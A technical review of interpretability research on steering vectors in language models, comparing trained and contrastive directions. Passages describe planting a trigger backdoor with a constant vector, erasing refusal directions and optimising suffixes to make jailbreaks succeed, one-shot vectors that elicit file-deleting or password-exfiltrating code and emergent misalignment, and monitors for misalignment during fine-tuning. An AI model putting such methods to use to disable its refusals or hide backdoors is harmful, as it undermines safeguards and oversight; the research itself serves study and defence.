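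### Vectors trained from scratch

Wang and colleagues also trained constant vectors without an adapter. They started each from a random vector of length 1, added it to the MLP's output, and adjusted it by gradient descent. On Risky/Safe they added the vector only at the last token before the answer, and on the other two tasks only at the codename's tokens. The trained vectors matched or outperformed the adapters on all three tasks.

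For Risky/Safe, *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* gives a cosine of about 0.5 between a trained vector and the average direction of a LoRA adapter in the same layer. This is about 40 times the chance level of 0.013 and much higher than the cosines Hsu and colleagues found between LoRA and ReFT. Only about a quarter of either vector's squared length lies along the other. The two may differ partly because the adapter acts on every token and the trained vector on just one.

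The comparison with a contrastive vector uses the Functions task, in which a random codename stands for a function, such as one that divides by four. The model's activations on "divide_by_four" should contain what its activations on the codename lack, so Wang and colleagues averaged the activations over many uses of the real name and subtracted the activations on the codename. They call the result the naïve steering vector. Adding it at the codename in early layers also worked well on the test.

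They describe the cosines between naïve and trained vectors as "very low". A trained vector was also no closer to the naïve vector for its own function than to those for other functions. The second finding is more informative because a naïve vector contains much besides the function's meaning. For example, "divide_by_four" is made of English words while the codename is made of random letters, and such spelling differences could dominate the vector in an early layer. This would lower every cosine, but if the trained and naïve vectors shared a representation of the function, matching pairs should still have higher cosines than mismatched ones, unless that representation was too small a part of the vectors to detect.

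The cosines could also be lower because of where the trained vectors are added. Gemma 3, like Gemma 2, normalises the MLP's output, and Wang and colleagues add their vectors before this normalisation. It multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which can rotate a vector. If the naïve vectors came from the residual stream, a fair comparison would first have to pass the trained vectors through the normalisation.

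### Disagreement between seeds

Wang and colleagues trained the vector for one function five times with different seeds and described the cosines between the resulting vectors as "appreciably low". A low cosine with the naïve vector could therefore come partly from noise in training. If two runs differed only by noise and had a cosine of 0.2, even a noise-free measurement of the direction they share would have a cosine of only √0.2, or about 0.45, with either. Noise wouldn't explain, however, why the matching pairs were no closer than the others.

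The random start may be responsible for much of this noise. If training adds the same vector of length L to every start, the expected cosine between two runs is about

L² / (L² + 1),

because the starts have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular to each other. The cosine would be 0.2 for L = 0.5 and 0.9 for L = 3. Wang and colleagues used no weight decay, a setting that gradually shrinks trained parameters, so nothing in the objective removed parts of the start that didn't affect the reply. They don't report the lengths of the trained vectors. Starting every run from zero would show how much of the disagreement comes from the start.

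Vectors trained from different seeds might also differ because different directions work equally well. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* suggests this explains the cosine of 0.5 on Risky/Safe. An experimenter could test the two explanations by removing the parts of the vectors that differ between runs. If those parts are left over from the vectors' starting values, the shared part alone should steer as well as before. If each run found its own effective direction, steering should weaken.

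### Does training find an existing representation?

Wang and colleagues propose what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis" to explain why the models generalise. They suggest that the original model already represents the concept, such as caution or the city of Tokyo, and that many of its circuits use that representation. Both LoRA and direct training would then find the corresponding vector. Adding it would improve performance on the training task and also change the answers to any other question that depends on the concept.

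Some evidence for this comes from the logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the model's output matrix to find the tokens it promotes most. For an adapter trained on safe choices, the top ten tokens included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also "clarinet". The tokens at the opposite end of a similar vector included "thrilling" and "exhilarating". The training replies were single letters, so this vocabulary must come from what the model had learned before.

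The evidence here is the tokens' shared meaning, because each individual match is weak. The highest cosines in these lists are 0.08 to 0.10. If token vectors were spread evenly through the space, a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.07 with the closest of Gemma 3's roughly 262,000 tokens, but its closest tokens would not share a meaning.

The logit lens gives the hypothesis less support for vectors trained from scratch. The top tokens for one such safety vector included a Chinese word for "reduce", but also "titleImageUrl" and "JDBC", and its highest cosine was 0.064. Wang and colleagues judged by hand how many of the top tokens across layers 20 to 29 concerned risk or safety, and found directly trained vectors less interpretable than those from adapters. For Tokyo, even the adapter's vector promoted fragments such as "teger" and "arrer". A lack of readable tokens is only weak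 evidence against the hypothesis, since a vector in an early or middle layer can affect the output through later layers without directly promoting any relevant word.

The Risky/Safe vector also seems to act on risk in general. The researchers rewrote the questions about the model's attitude to risk so that they no longer addressed the model as "you". The effect of fine-tuning changed little, and a steering vector worked in roughly the same layers for both versions. This fits a vector for risk better than a separate mechanism for self-knowledge.

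Bozoukov and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They trained one model on both risky decisions and insecure code, and for each method the vectors for the two tasks had a cosine of 0.02 or less in absolute value. With the vector from the other task, the model described the behaviour correctly in only 10 to 22 per cent of answers. Training therefore doesn't appear to find one general direction for self-awareness.

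They don't report cosines between methods for the same task, but their other figures show that the methods didn't fully agree. A rank-one adapter's output always lies along b, so the principal component of that output should be parallel to b. The risky-decisions b should then have cosines of equal magnitude with the insecure-code b and the insecure-code principal component. The reported values are 0.02 and −0.27, so the principal component probably includes changes from elsewhere in the network.

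The seed result is hard to reconcile with the strict form of the hypothesis, in which the model has one vector for the concept and training recovers it. If that were true, five runs on the same function should give nearly the same vector. A weaker form remains plausible, in which the circuits that use the concept respond to many different vectors and training finds one that activates them. This would explain why a vector trained only on inputs and outputs also lets the model describe the function in words. But then a trained vector wouldn't reliably show how the model normally represents the concept.

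### A constant vector with a conditional effect

In Wang and colleagues' fourth task, the model should choose the risky option if the prompt contains a trigger and the safe option otherwise. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input activates. A constant vector added at the last token produced this behaviour with about 100 per cent accuracy on new examples of the same kind, even though the vector was the same whether or not the trigger was present.

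Attention offers a possible explanation. A token draws information from an earlier token in proportion to a score that compares the first token's query with the second token's key. Ignoring normalisation, adding x to the last token's activation h changes its score for an earlier token with activation h_s to

(W_Q h)ᵀ(W_K h_s) + (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K h_s),

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. The second term depends on h_s although x is constant. If x makes the last token attend to the trigger, and the information it draws from there happens to promote risk, the model takes the gamble only when the trigger is in the prompt.

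In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in all layers with those of the unsteered model, and the trigger stopped working. The trigger therefore depends on the vector's effect on attention, though the test doesn't show which tokens or heads matter.

If this explanation is right, the trained vector need not resemble a contrastive vector for risk. A vector that separates risky from safe answers would tend to promote risk on every prompt, whereas this one makes the model check for a trigger. The backdoor models failed the out-of-context test, in which they were asked whether they had a backdoor. They did worse than the original model whether they were trained with LoRA or constant vectors, so this task shows only that the vector learned the condition.

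### Refusal directions found by gradient descent

Refusal allows a closer comparison, because the mean difference is known to control it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained refusal directions in seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Their method, Refusal Direction Optimization (RDO), starts from a random unit vector r and minimises three losses:

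- The addition loss is low if adding r makes the model refuse harmless requests.
- The ablation loss is low if the model answers harmful requests when r is erased from the activations.
- The retain loss penalises changes to the model's replies to harmless requests when r is erased.

Erasing r means replacing each activation x with x − r(rᵀx) at every layer and token. A constant vector is usually trained with only the first of these losses.

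The setup makes agreement with the mean difference more likely in several ways. Wollschläger and colleagues trained r at the layer the mean difference came from and added r at the same length as the mean difference. They also used the mean difference to generate the training replies, erasing it to get answers to harmful requests and adding it to get refusals of harmless ones. The retain loss penalizes side effects, and in theory this penalty can move a trained direction towards the mean difference.

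Even so, the two directions had different side effects. Averaged over the seven models, erasing either one made about 72 per cent of attacks in the JailbreakBench benchmark succeed. Subtracting a fixed amount of the trained direction gave 70 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the mean difference. Erasing the mean difference lowered TruthfulQA scores by 5.6 points on average, compared with 3.1 for the trained direction. The mean difference probably contains something that the models use for truthfulness but don't need for refusal.

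Wollschläger and colleagues don't give the cosine between the two directions, so these differences could reflect a small angle or a large one. The post *Exploring the multi dimensional refusal subspace* reports cosines as low as 0.3 between mean differences and probes for refusal. Its probes also differed between seeds, so the instability isn't limited to vectors trained on the model's replies.

In Llama-3-8B, more than 80 per cent of attacks succeeded after erasing a direction trained with a mixture of the addition and ablation losses, compared with about 20 per cent for a direction trained with the addition loss alone. A vector trained only to produce refusal can therefore miss much of what the model uses to refuse harmful requests. The third axis in the earlier three-dimensional example is a direction of this kind. The mean difference is less likely to have this problem because it comes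 from activations on harmful prompts.

### A cone of working directions

Wollschläger and colleagues also trained sets of perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N such that every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λᵢ below zero,

controls refusal. These combinations form a cone. At each training step, the method computes the losses for the basis vectors and for random unit vectors from the cone, updates the basis and makes it perpendicular again.

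They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model and tested each cone by erasing 256 directions drawn at random from it. Each cone contains infinitely many refusal directions, but they aren't all equally effective. The least effective ones became much worse as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly at five dimensions.

Two directions from such a cone can have any cosine from 0 to 1. If training runs ended at random points in a five-dimensional cone, the average cosine between them would be about 0.70, and in a two-dimensional cone it would be 0.81. A small cone therefore explains moderate disagreement between runs or methods. Cosines would be near zero only if the runs ended near different edges of the cone, the set of working directions were much larger, or the directions had large components that have no effect.

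### Testing whether directions act independently

A cosine of zero doesn't show that two directions act independently. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction constrained to be perpendicular to the mean difference. The constraint fixed the cosine at zero, so that value doesn't show which direction unconstrained training would find.

Erasing a direction v leaves the projection onto a perpendicular direction r unchanged within the same layer, but later layers compute their outputs from the altered activations, so the projection onto r can change there. Wollschläger and colleagues took two perpendicular directions, erased each one separately on 128 harmful requests, and measured the cosine between the other direction and the last token's activation at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

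They call two directions representationally independent if erasing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged in all the layers under study. To find such directions, they added a loss term that penalised any change in these cosines over the first 90 per cent of layers. They then searched for directions independent of the mean difference and of every direction already found. Several of these still controlled refusal much better than random vectors, though those found later tended to be weaker.

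Erasing several independent directions together removed more refusals than erasing one. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more worked better than erasing the mean difference. Erasing several mean differences from different layers did not give a similar improvement. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions belong to distinct mechanisms.

But the single linear readout described earlier could give the same result. Suppose refusal depends only on r̂ᵀh, and two perpendicular unit vectors u₁ and u₂ have cosines c₁ and c₂ with r̂. Erasing both changes the readout to

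r̂ᵀh − c₁(u₁ᵀh) − c₂(u₂ᵀh).

If both subtracted terms are positive, erasing both vectors weakens refusal more than erasing either alone. Erasing u₁ also leaves u₂ᵀh unchanged, so the pair could pass the independence test if the layers in between don't mix them. Passing the test shows that neither direction affects the other's presence in the activations, but the last layers could still combine them into one decision to refuse.

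Text in a prompt can affect at least one of these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes for harmful prompts both to produce a compliant reply and to suppress the first independent direction. The suffixes greatly reduced the direction's presence, and 36 per cent of attacks succeeded, about as many as when the direction itself was erased. Erasing the mean difference made 53 to 80 per cent of attacks succeed, depending on the model. Because the optimisation explicitly rewarded suppressing the direction, the result does not show that ordinary jailbreaks act on it.

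## How many different directions produce the same behaviour

If many directions produce the same behaviour, a trained vector could differ from the contrastive one simply because training arrived at a different one of those directions. The differences between seeds in out-of-context reasoning suggested that this happens. Searches for such directions have had very different results. One found hundreds of perpendicular vectors that make a model write code, while another failed to find a second vector that improved mathematical reasoning as much as the first.

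### Eight hundred vectors for writing code

In 2024 Jacob G-W and Alex Turner reported more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that made the small chat model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in code. They began with an unsupervised method, which has no target behaviour. It searches for vectors of length 7 that change the activations at layer 16 as much as possible when added at layer 8. One of these vectors happened to make the model answer a question about building a bomb by writing a Python class called "Bomb".

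They then trained a new vector at layer 8 to produce the same average activation at layer 16 as the original vector did on one prompt. After every step of gradient descent, they removed the new vector's components along the original and all the vectors already found. The search produced 1,558 vectors before new ones shrank towards zero. The maximum possible was 2,048, the number of dimensions in the model's residual stream.

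The effect faded along the series. Most vectors up to the high 800s made the model write code, usually in Python. Number 894 made it decline and then offer pseudocode. After about number 1,030, most replies either refused or complied with the harmful request in plain text. After 1,300, most were refusals, which are the model's normal response. The next-token probabilities on the bomb prompt stayed very close to those under the original vector for about 700 vectors.

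The new vectors needed a length of about 20 to have this effect. When the researchers shortened some of them to the original vector's length of 7, the model refused as usual.

One linear readout could in principle account for 800 such vectors, but if they were equally effective, each could have a cosine of at most 0.035 with the readout. A vector of length 20 would then affect the readout no more than a vector of length 0.7 pointing along it. If this explanation is right, that much shorter vector should also produce code.

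But averages of the vectors didn't behave as a linear readout predicts. The projection of an average is the average of the projections, so averaging 20 working vectors should give another working vector. Instead, the model refused. When the researchers scaled the averages up to the length of the individual vectors, the model produced code again. A response that grows with the square of the vector's length would fit both results. If each vector has effect q‖v‖² and perpendicular vectors don't interact, the average of n vectors has only 1/n of the effect of a single vector, and restoring the length restores the effect. Such a response would be the same for v and −v, which would be easy to check. It would also mean that the model really has hundreds of directions for this behaviour, although only at high strength.

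### Vectors trained on a single example

Steering vectors trained directly on replies can also differ while having similar effects. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) trained four vectors for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each on one example. The prompt was a request for a Python web server and included harmless opening code. Each vector made a different harmful continuation more likely: deleting the server's files, sending out its password file, running any command a visitor sends, or opening a remote connection for an attacker.

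Dunefsky was testing for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. All four vectors had this effect. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model used the string "suppress" in 3 to 19 of 100 answers, depending on the vector, and never without steering. Dunefsky also had to add a separate vector against refusal, but that vector alone never produced the string.

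The cosines between the four vectors ranged from 0.22 to 0.37, with a median of 0.27. The chance level in the model's 5,120 dimensions is 0.011. If the vectors consist of one shared direction plus unrelated parts, a cosine of 0.27 means about 27 per cent of each vector's squared length lies along the shared direction. In an informal check, the average of the vectors still produced misaligned answers, as expected if they share a direction.

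These cosines are high given how little the training objective constrains the vector's direction. The objective was only to bring the log-probability of the harmful code to a set target, a fraction of its value when the prompt explicitly requests harmful code. That is one equation with 5,120 unknowns, so a vector in almost any direction could satisfy it if scaled to the right length. The vectors are probably similar because gradient descent follows the directions to which the reply is most sensitive.

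The shared part may not represent misalignment. All four examples pair a request for the same kind of program with harmful code, so the shared part may instead represent features of Python or computer security. A fifth vector, trained to make the model answer a question about passing the time with "Killing all humans", had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.11 with the others. Those cosines are seven to ten times the chance level, but under the same assumption only about 3 per cent of the fifth vector's squared length lies along the direction the other four share.

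Steering strength also changed what a vector appeared to represent. With the remote-connection vector, general signs of misalignment were most common at low strength, while at high strength the answers turned to code and hacking. Dunefsky speculates that only the general part of the vector makes sense in an unrelated conversation, until strong steering overrides the conversation. Two vectors could therefore seem equivalent when compared at one strength but produce different behaviour at another.

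### What behaviour alone can identify

The claim of Venkatesh and Kurapath that v and v + v₀ are equivalent whenever Jv₀ = 0 rests on three assumptions:

- The model's functions are differentiable almost everywhere, so a linear approximation exists.
- The prompts are varied enough that different levels of a trait produce distinguishable activations.
- The matrix J has a rank of at least one, so steering can have some effect.

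These assumptions don't guarantee that a suitable v₀ exists. As evidence that one does, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how many dimensions the activations occupy on 200 prompts. They found effective ranks of about 60 in Llama-3.1-8B and 120 to 140 in Qwen2.5-3B, and treated the remaining dimensions as having no effect on the output. But pushing activations along a direction can strongly affect the output even if they rarely vary along it on their own. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify the connection to J. Also, if they took one activation per prompt, the activations could span at most 200 dimensions in any model.

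Venkatesh and Kurapath's own logit measurements suggest that perpendicular directions do matter. Adding a random perpendicular vector as long as v changed Qwen's logits 85 to 105 per cent as much as v did, and Llama's 54 to 84 per cent as much. They emphasise that replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the logits even more. In Qwen, the change from adding the perpendicular vector was 0.67 to 0.73 times the change from replacing v. If the model responds equally to all directions, this ratio should be about 1/√2, or 0.71, because the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times that length. The trait classifiers mostly registered small differences, so the random vectors seem to have changed parts of the output that the classifiers didn't measure.

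The argument also considers only the model's output. An experimenter who can read activations has more evidence and can check, for example, whether they move along v₀ when the model shows the behaviour without steering. The abstract of an earlier version, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, mentions structural assumptions such as statistical independence and sparsity. The later version leaves open whether these assumptions would single out one vector.

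### Vectors trained for mathematical reasoning

The best evidence for a small number of directions comes from a harder task. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained constant vectors to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, a program checked the answers, and training made the better solutions more likely. Each vector started at zero. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with answers sampled from the model's probabilities.

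| What was trained | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| One vector, last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| One vector, most other layers | 35–40% | 20–25% |
| A vector in every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| The whole model | 43.8% | 26.4% |

Layers 23 and 24 in Qwen did much worse than their neighbours, at about 21 per cent. Sinii and colleagues traced this to the normalisation at the start of layer 25, which limited the vectors' effect.

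They then trained two more vectors at layers 14 and 15, each perpendicular to those already found at the same layer. Neither matched the original, and accuracy fell with each additional vector. They contrast this with the 800 code vectors. The result shows only that the perpendicular vectors were less effective.

Vectors from different layers also seemed to differ at first. Sinii and colleagues added a vector at an early layer and measured how it shifted the activations at each later layer. In Qwen, the shift caused by the layer 0 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.31 with the vector trained at layer 1, but only 0.08 with the one trained at layer 14 and 0.02 with the one trained at layer 24. They concluded that an early vector doesn't work by producing the vectors trained at later layers.

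The vectors for neighbouring layers come from separate training runs. In Qwen, the shift reaching the next layer usually had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 with that layer's own vector. In the first half of Llama, the cosine was 0.2 to 0.3. Both ranges are far above chance, so independent runs found partly the same direction, even with a noisy reward and a layer of computation in between.

The shifts were much more alike at the output. Sinii and colleagues averaged the shift each vector produced after the final layer. In Qwen, the average shifts from all layers except the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, though they still formed two groups, layers 0–17 and layers 18–26. The last layer's shift had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. Llama showed a similar pattern.

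Vectors that look unrelated at the layer where they are added can therefore have similar effects later in the model. Comparing those later effects could reveal agreement between a trained vector and a contrastive one that their cosine similarity doesn't show. The comparison needs a control, because vectors for unrelated behaviours might also shift the output in similar ways. Part of the similarity here could come from a general change. Qwen's accuracy rose from 14.3 to 24.8 per cent without any training when it always chose the most probable token, so any vector that made its choices less random would raise accuracy too.

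### What the last two layers learned

The last layer's vector mostly changes the first word. In Qwen, its closest token was "To", with a cosine of 0.37, and it most increased the probability of "To" at the start of the solution. When Sinii and colleagues instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering the model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about 75 per cent of the vector's gain.

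The effect was weaker in Llama, where the favoured first word was "Step". Adding that word worked better than the vector when the model always chose the most probable token, perhaps because the vector also disturbs later words. Vectors trained on a different set of problems favoured the same two words. A contrastive vector built from good and bad reasoning could easily miss an opening word like this, especially if it used activations from the middle of the solutions.

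In Qwen, the vector one layer earlier also promotes "To", along with line breaks and the marks that begin Python comments, but it favours words such as "calculations" over "solution". Adding the vector after the final block's attention kept more than half of the gain in Qwen and about 70 per cent in Llama. In Qwen, adding it only to the value input of one attention head recovered the rest.

This works because attention weights sum to 1. If every token's value input receives the same vector s, the head's output changes by

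W_O W_V s,

whatever the attention pattern. One layer can thus turn a constant vector into a different constant vector, which is one way for unlike vectors to have the same effect. In Llama, no single head accounted for the rest of the gain. In both models, a vector trained directly after attention did about as well as the original.

The vectors also worked in related models. Sinii and colleagues moved sets of vectors, with one vector per layer, between base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same model. In 13 of 14 transfers, the vectors gave between 5 and 94 per cent of the gain from vectors trained on the receiving model, and in the other they reduced accuracy slightly. So some of what the vectors use must survive fine-tuning. But when the two Llama models used different prompt templates, the transferred vectors gave no gain, so they also depend on the format of the text.

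### Why the counts differ

The number of directions that produce a behaviour depends on how long the vectors are allowed to be. If one readout controls the behaviour, at most four perpendicular vectors can each have half the effect of the best vector at the same length. The code vectors had no length limit and grew to about three times the length of the original, so the search could accept directions that have very little effect for their length.

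The starting vectors also differ. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, so it should have moved the reasoning vector towards the most effective direction. If a vector lies exactly along the readout, no vector perpendicular to it has a first-order effect. The original code vector came from a search for large changes of any kind, so it could have a small cosine with whatever controls code. That would leave most of the readout available to later vectors. Repeating the series starting from a mean difference between code and prose, or from a vector trained to produce code, would test this. If the series ended much sooner, it would suggest that a few efficient directions control the behaviour.

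Steering a model to write code is also easier than steering it to solve a problem. Once the first few tokens begin a Python class, the model will probably continue it without much more steering. A mathematical solution has to remain coherent for hundreds of tokens, so a long vector with side effects is more likely to fail. The results for random directions with context-dependent strength also varied by task, matching the probe for C++ but not for ornate vocabulary.

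Finally, a failed search doesn't prove that no other vector exists. The code vectors were trained to match a full set of activations, which gave gradient descent detailed information at each step. The reasoning vectors were trained only on whether answers were correct, so a perpendicular vector with a weak initial effect could have received too little signal to improve, even if a good one existed.

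### Directions the model normally leaves idle

A trained direction can control a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes this problem for activation patching, in which an experimenter copies part of the model's internal state from one input to another. If the output changes, researchers often conclude that the copied part carries the relevant information.

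The illusion combines two perpendicular directions in the MLP's inner layer. Activations differ between the inputs along the disconnected direction, but the output matrix W_out erases it. The dormant direction could affect the output, but the model's activations hardly vary along it. Copying either one alone therefore does nothing. Now take

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2.

If the two inputs differ by Δ along the disconnected direction, they differ by Δ/√2 along v. Copying this difference changes the MLP's output by

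(Δ/2) W_out v_dormant.

The disconnected direction supplies the variation, and the dormant direction turns it into an effect. Makelov and colleagues prove that the effect is largest when the two directions have equal weight.

Steering doesn't need the disconnected part, because the experimenter changes the activations directly. A trained constant vector, or the output direction b of a rank-one adapter, can point straight along a dormant direction, like the third axis in the three-dimensional example. Good performance would then show that the later layers can respond to that direction, but a contrastive vector would have almost no component along it.

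Tanyel and Ayvaz note in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) that Wu and other researchers disputed the explanation of the patching result in a published reply. One reason for caution is that a disconnected part is almost unavoidable in the MLP's inner layer. If that layer is four times as wide as the stream, W_out erases at least three-quarters of its dimensions, so even a direction that the model uses may have a large disconnected part. The label "dormant" also depends on the inputs, because a direction that is idle on one set of prompts may be active on another.

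### How to test for an idle direction

Tanyel and Ayvaz compare a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state, which involves no training. Let Δ be the difference between the two states and r the gradient of the log-odds of the desired answer. To first order, copying the whole state changes the log-odds by rᵀΔ, and copying only the part along a unit vector d changes them by

(rᵀd)(dᵀΔ).

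The effects of perpendicular parts add up to the whole. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts push the answer back. The largest possible effect of a single direction is

(rᵀΔ + ‖r‖‖Δ‖) / 2,

which it reaches halfway between the directions of r and Δ. With the earlier values r = (1, 0, 3) and Δ = (2, 1, 0), copying the whole state has an effect of 2, but the best single direction has an effect of about 4.5.

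Such excesses are common. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying along it produces a chosen answer. In six small models classifying film reviews, the learned direction at the last state before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of the whole state. Training the direction to match the whole state's effect, rather than to have as large an effect as possible, removed most of the excess. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how far r is from the contrastive direction Δ. If r and Δ are each about the same for every pair of inputs, the cosine between them is at most 0.33 when the ratio is 2.0, and at most 0.12 when it is 4.8.

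To apply this test, an experimenter copies the whole state at the same layer and token from an input that shows the behaviour to one that doesn't. If the copied state has no effect but the trained direction has one, the model probably doesn't use that place for the behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz found such places inside the network, where the learned directions acted mostly by changing attention. Copying one token's state can miss information that the model keeps at other tokens too, so they also tried copying it together with another region and used the larger effect.

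The whole-state test identifies idle places, but a place that the model uses can still contain idle directions. To check a direction, an experimenter can project the model's activations onto it and compare ordinary examples with and without the behaviour. For the code vectors, the experimenter could ask the unsteered model for programs and check whether any of the 800 directions become active. If none do, the vectors probably work through responses that the model doesn't use when it writes code normally.

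Another check is to erase the direction while the model shows the behaviour. If the behaviour disappears, and erasing random directions doesn't have the same effect, the behaviour probably depends on that direction. If the behaviour remains, the model may not be using the direction, or it may be using several directions that carry the same information. Erasing a group of directions together, as Wollschläger and colleagues did for refusal, can help distinguish these cases.

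## Activation shifts after fine-tuning against contrastive vectors

Sinii and colleagues found, for mathematical reasoning, that trained vectors can look unrelated at the layers where they enter a model but have similar effects in later layers. The same could be true of a trained direction and a contrastive one. Researchers can check by comparing the contrastive vector with the activation shift, the average difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. The shift includes the network's full response to the changed weights. Researchers can also measure it after full fine-tuning, which has no single output direction to compare.

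### From the written direction to the shift

Suppose two models read the same text and differ only by a rank-one adapter, baᵀ, on the MLP's output matrix in one layer of a model such as Llama. The matrix receives the same input x in both models, so the average shift at its output is mean(aᵀx) · b. Kunda and colleagues derive this constant vector from such an adapter. Unless mean(aᵀx) is zero, any contrastive vector has the same absolute cosine with the average shift as with b.

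Later layers then respond to the change. Let J_ts be the matrix that describes how a small push at token s affects the activation of token t at some later layer. The shift there is approximately

(aᵀx₁) J_t1 b + (aᵀx₂) J_t2 b + …

The activation shift, averaged over tokens, is a single matrix multiplied by b, and it generally points in a different direction from b. The matrix depends on the text, so the same adapter can cause different shifts on code and on conversation.

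The earlier three-dimensional example shows how large the change can be. Take the contrastive vector Δμ = (2, 1, 0) and an adapter that writes b = (0, 0, 1). The two are perpendicular. Now suppose the next layer multiplies the third coordinate by 4 and adds the result to the first coordinate. After that layer, the shift is

(0, 0, 1) + (4, 0, 0) = (4, 0, 1).

Its cosine with Δμ is 0.87, but its cosine with b is only 0.24. The layer leaves Δμ unchanged because the third entry of Δμ is zero, so an experimenter would extract the same contrastive vector before and after the layer. Agreement would still rise from 0 to 0.87 in that one layer.

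### When the two models read different text

Fine-tuning changes what a model writes, so the choice of text affects the measured shift. Let T_f be replies from the fine-tuned model and T₀ replies from the original, and let h_f(T) and h₀(T) be the two models' average activations on text T. If each model reads its own replies, the difference is

h_f(T_f) − h₀(T₀) = [h_f(T_f) − h₀(T_f)] + [h₀(T_f) − h₀(T₀)].

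The first bracket is the shift in activations on identical text. The second is the difference between the original model's activations on two sets of replies, so it would be the same if a person had written those replies. If fine-tuning made the replies malicious, the second bracket is a contrastive vector for malice.

This kind of comparison can show agreement even when the same-text shift is perpendicular to the contrastive vector. If the second bracket points in the same direction as the contrastive vector, the cosine is 0.71 when the two brackets are equally long and 0.95 when the second is three times as long as the first.

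Giving both models the same replies removes the second bracket, but the comparison isn't completely neutral. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B is less uncertain about the next token when it reads its own text than when it reads text from other models. The base version, which has had no chat training, showed no such gap. If the original and fine-tuned models both read the fine-tuned model's replies, only the fine-tuned model is reading its own text, which could contribute to the shift. Measuring activations on prompts avoids this problem because neither model wrote them, but it may miss changes that appear only once the model starts to answer.

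The measured similarity also depends on whether researchers compare shifts or whole activations. *Personality Vector* (2025) compared a model prompted to adopt a personality with one fine-tuned for it, and found cosines above 0.90 at every layer. But the two models' activations share a large component unrelated to personality. Suppose prompting and fine-tuning change an activation in directions perpendicular to each other and to the activation itself, and each change is 30 per cent as long as the activation. The resulting activations would have a cosine of 1/1.09, or 0.92. Subtracting the original activation first would give a cosine of 0.

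### How much the shift varies between prompts

An average shift describes fine-tuning well only if activations on individual prompts shift in similar directions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this on models with emergent misalignment. They used LoRA to fine-tune two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on narrow datasets such as insecure code, and recorded activations after the last layer on prompts alone. Activations on training prompts and unrelated evaluation prompts shifted in moderately to highly similar directions. At the last token of the prompt, the shifts were more alike when the prompts' activations had overlapped more before fine-tuning.

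*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found similar shifts on training and evaluation prompts, and explains them as the same weight change acting on similar inputs. A rank-one adapter shifts the activations of two prompts by similar amounts along b if their values of aᵀx are similar. This would explain how training on one kind of prompt can affect others, but it doesn't show that the common shift represents misalignment.

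The shift can also contain the subject matter of the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent used average activation differences to work out what a model had been fine-tuned on. It did about as well when the fine-tuned model was compared with the base model, although those differences also included the effects of chat training. A shift from training on insecure code may therefore contain programming as well as harm.

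### Movement along trait vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed using contrastive vectors to track activation shifts after fine-tuning, mainly for the traits of evil, sycophancy and hallucination. To build the evil vector, they prompt the unmodified model to answer questions in either an evil or a helpful way, filter the replies, and take the difference between the mean activations on the two sets. They then project the activation shift caused by fine-tuning onto this vector to measure how far the model has moved along it.

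In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evil vector for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, starting from 1,000 pairs of replies for each model. They then fine-tuned the models with rank-16 LoRA on harmful and harmless datasets, and regularly measured the share of misaligned answers during training. They classed a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) as dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

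For each model, Nghiem and colleagues fitted predictors of the misalignment rate on four datasets and tested them on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. Besides the evil vector, they tried seven contrastive vectors for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They took these vectors from the last token of prompts that told the original model to show or avoid each trait.

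| What the predictor used | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement along the evil vector | 0.939 | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Length of the average shift | 0.959 | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Seven directions fitted to earlier shifts and misalignment rates | 0.960 | 19.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along the seven trait vectors | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |

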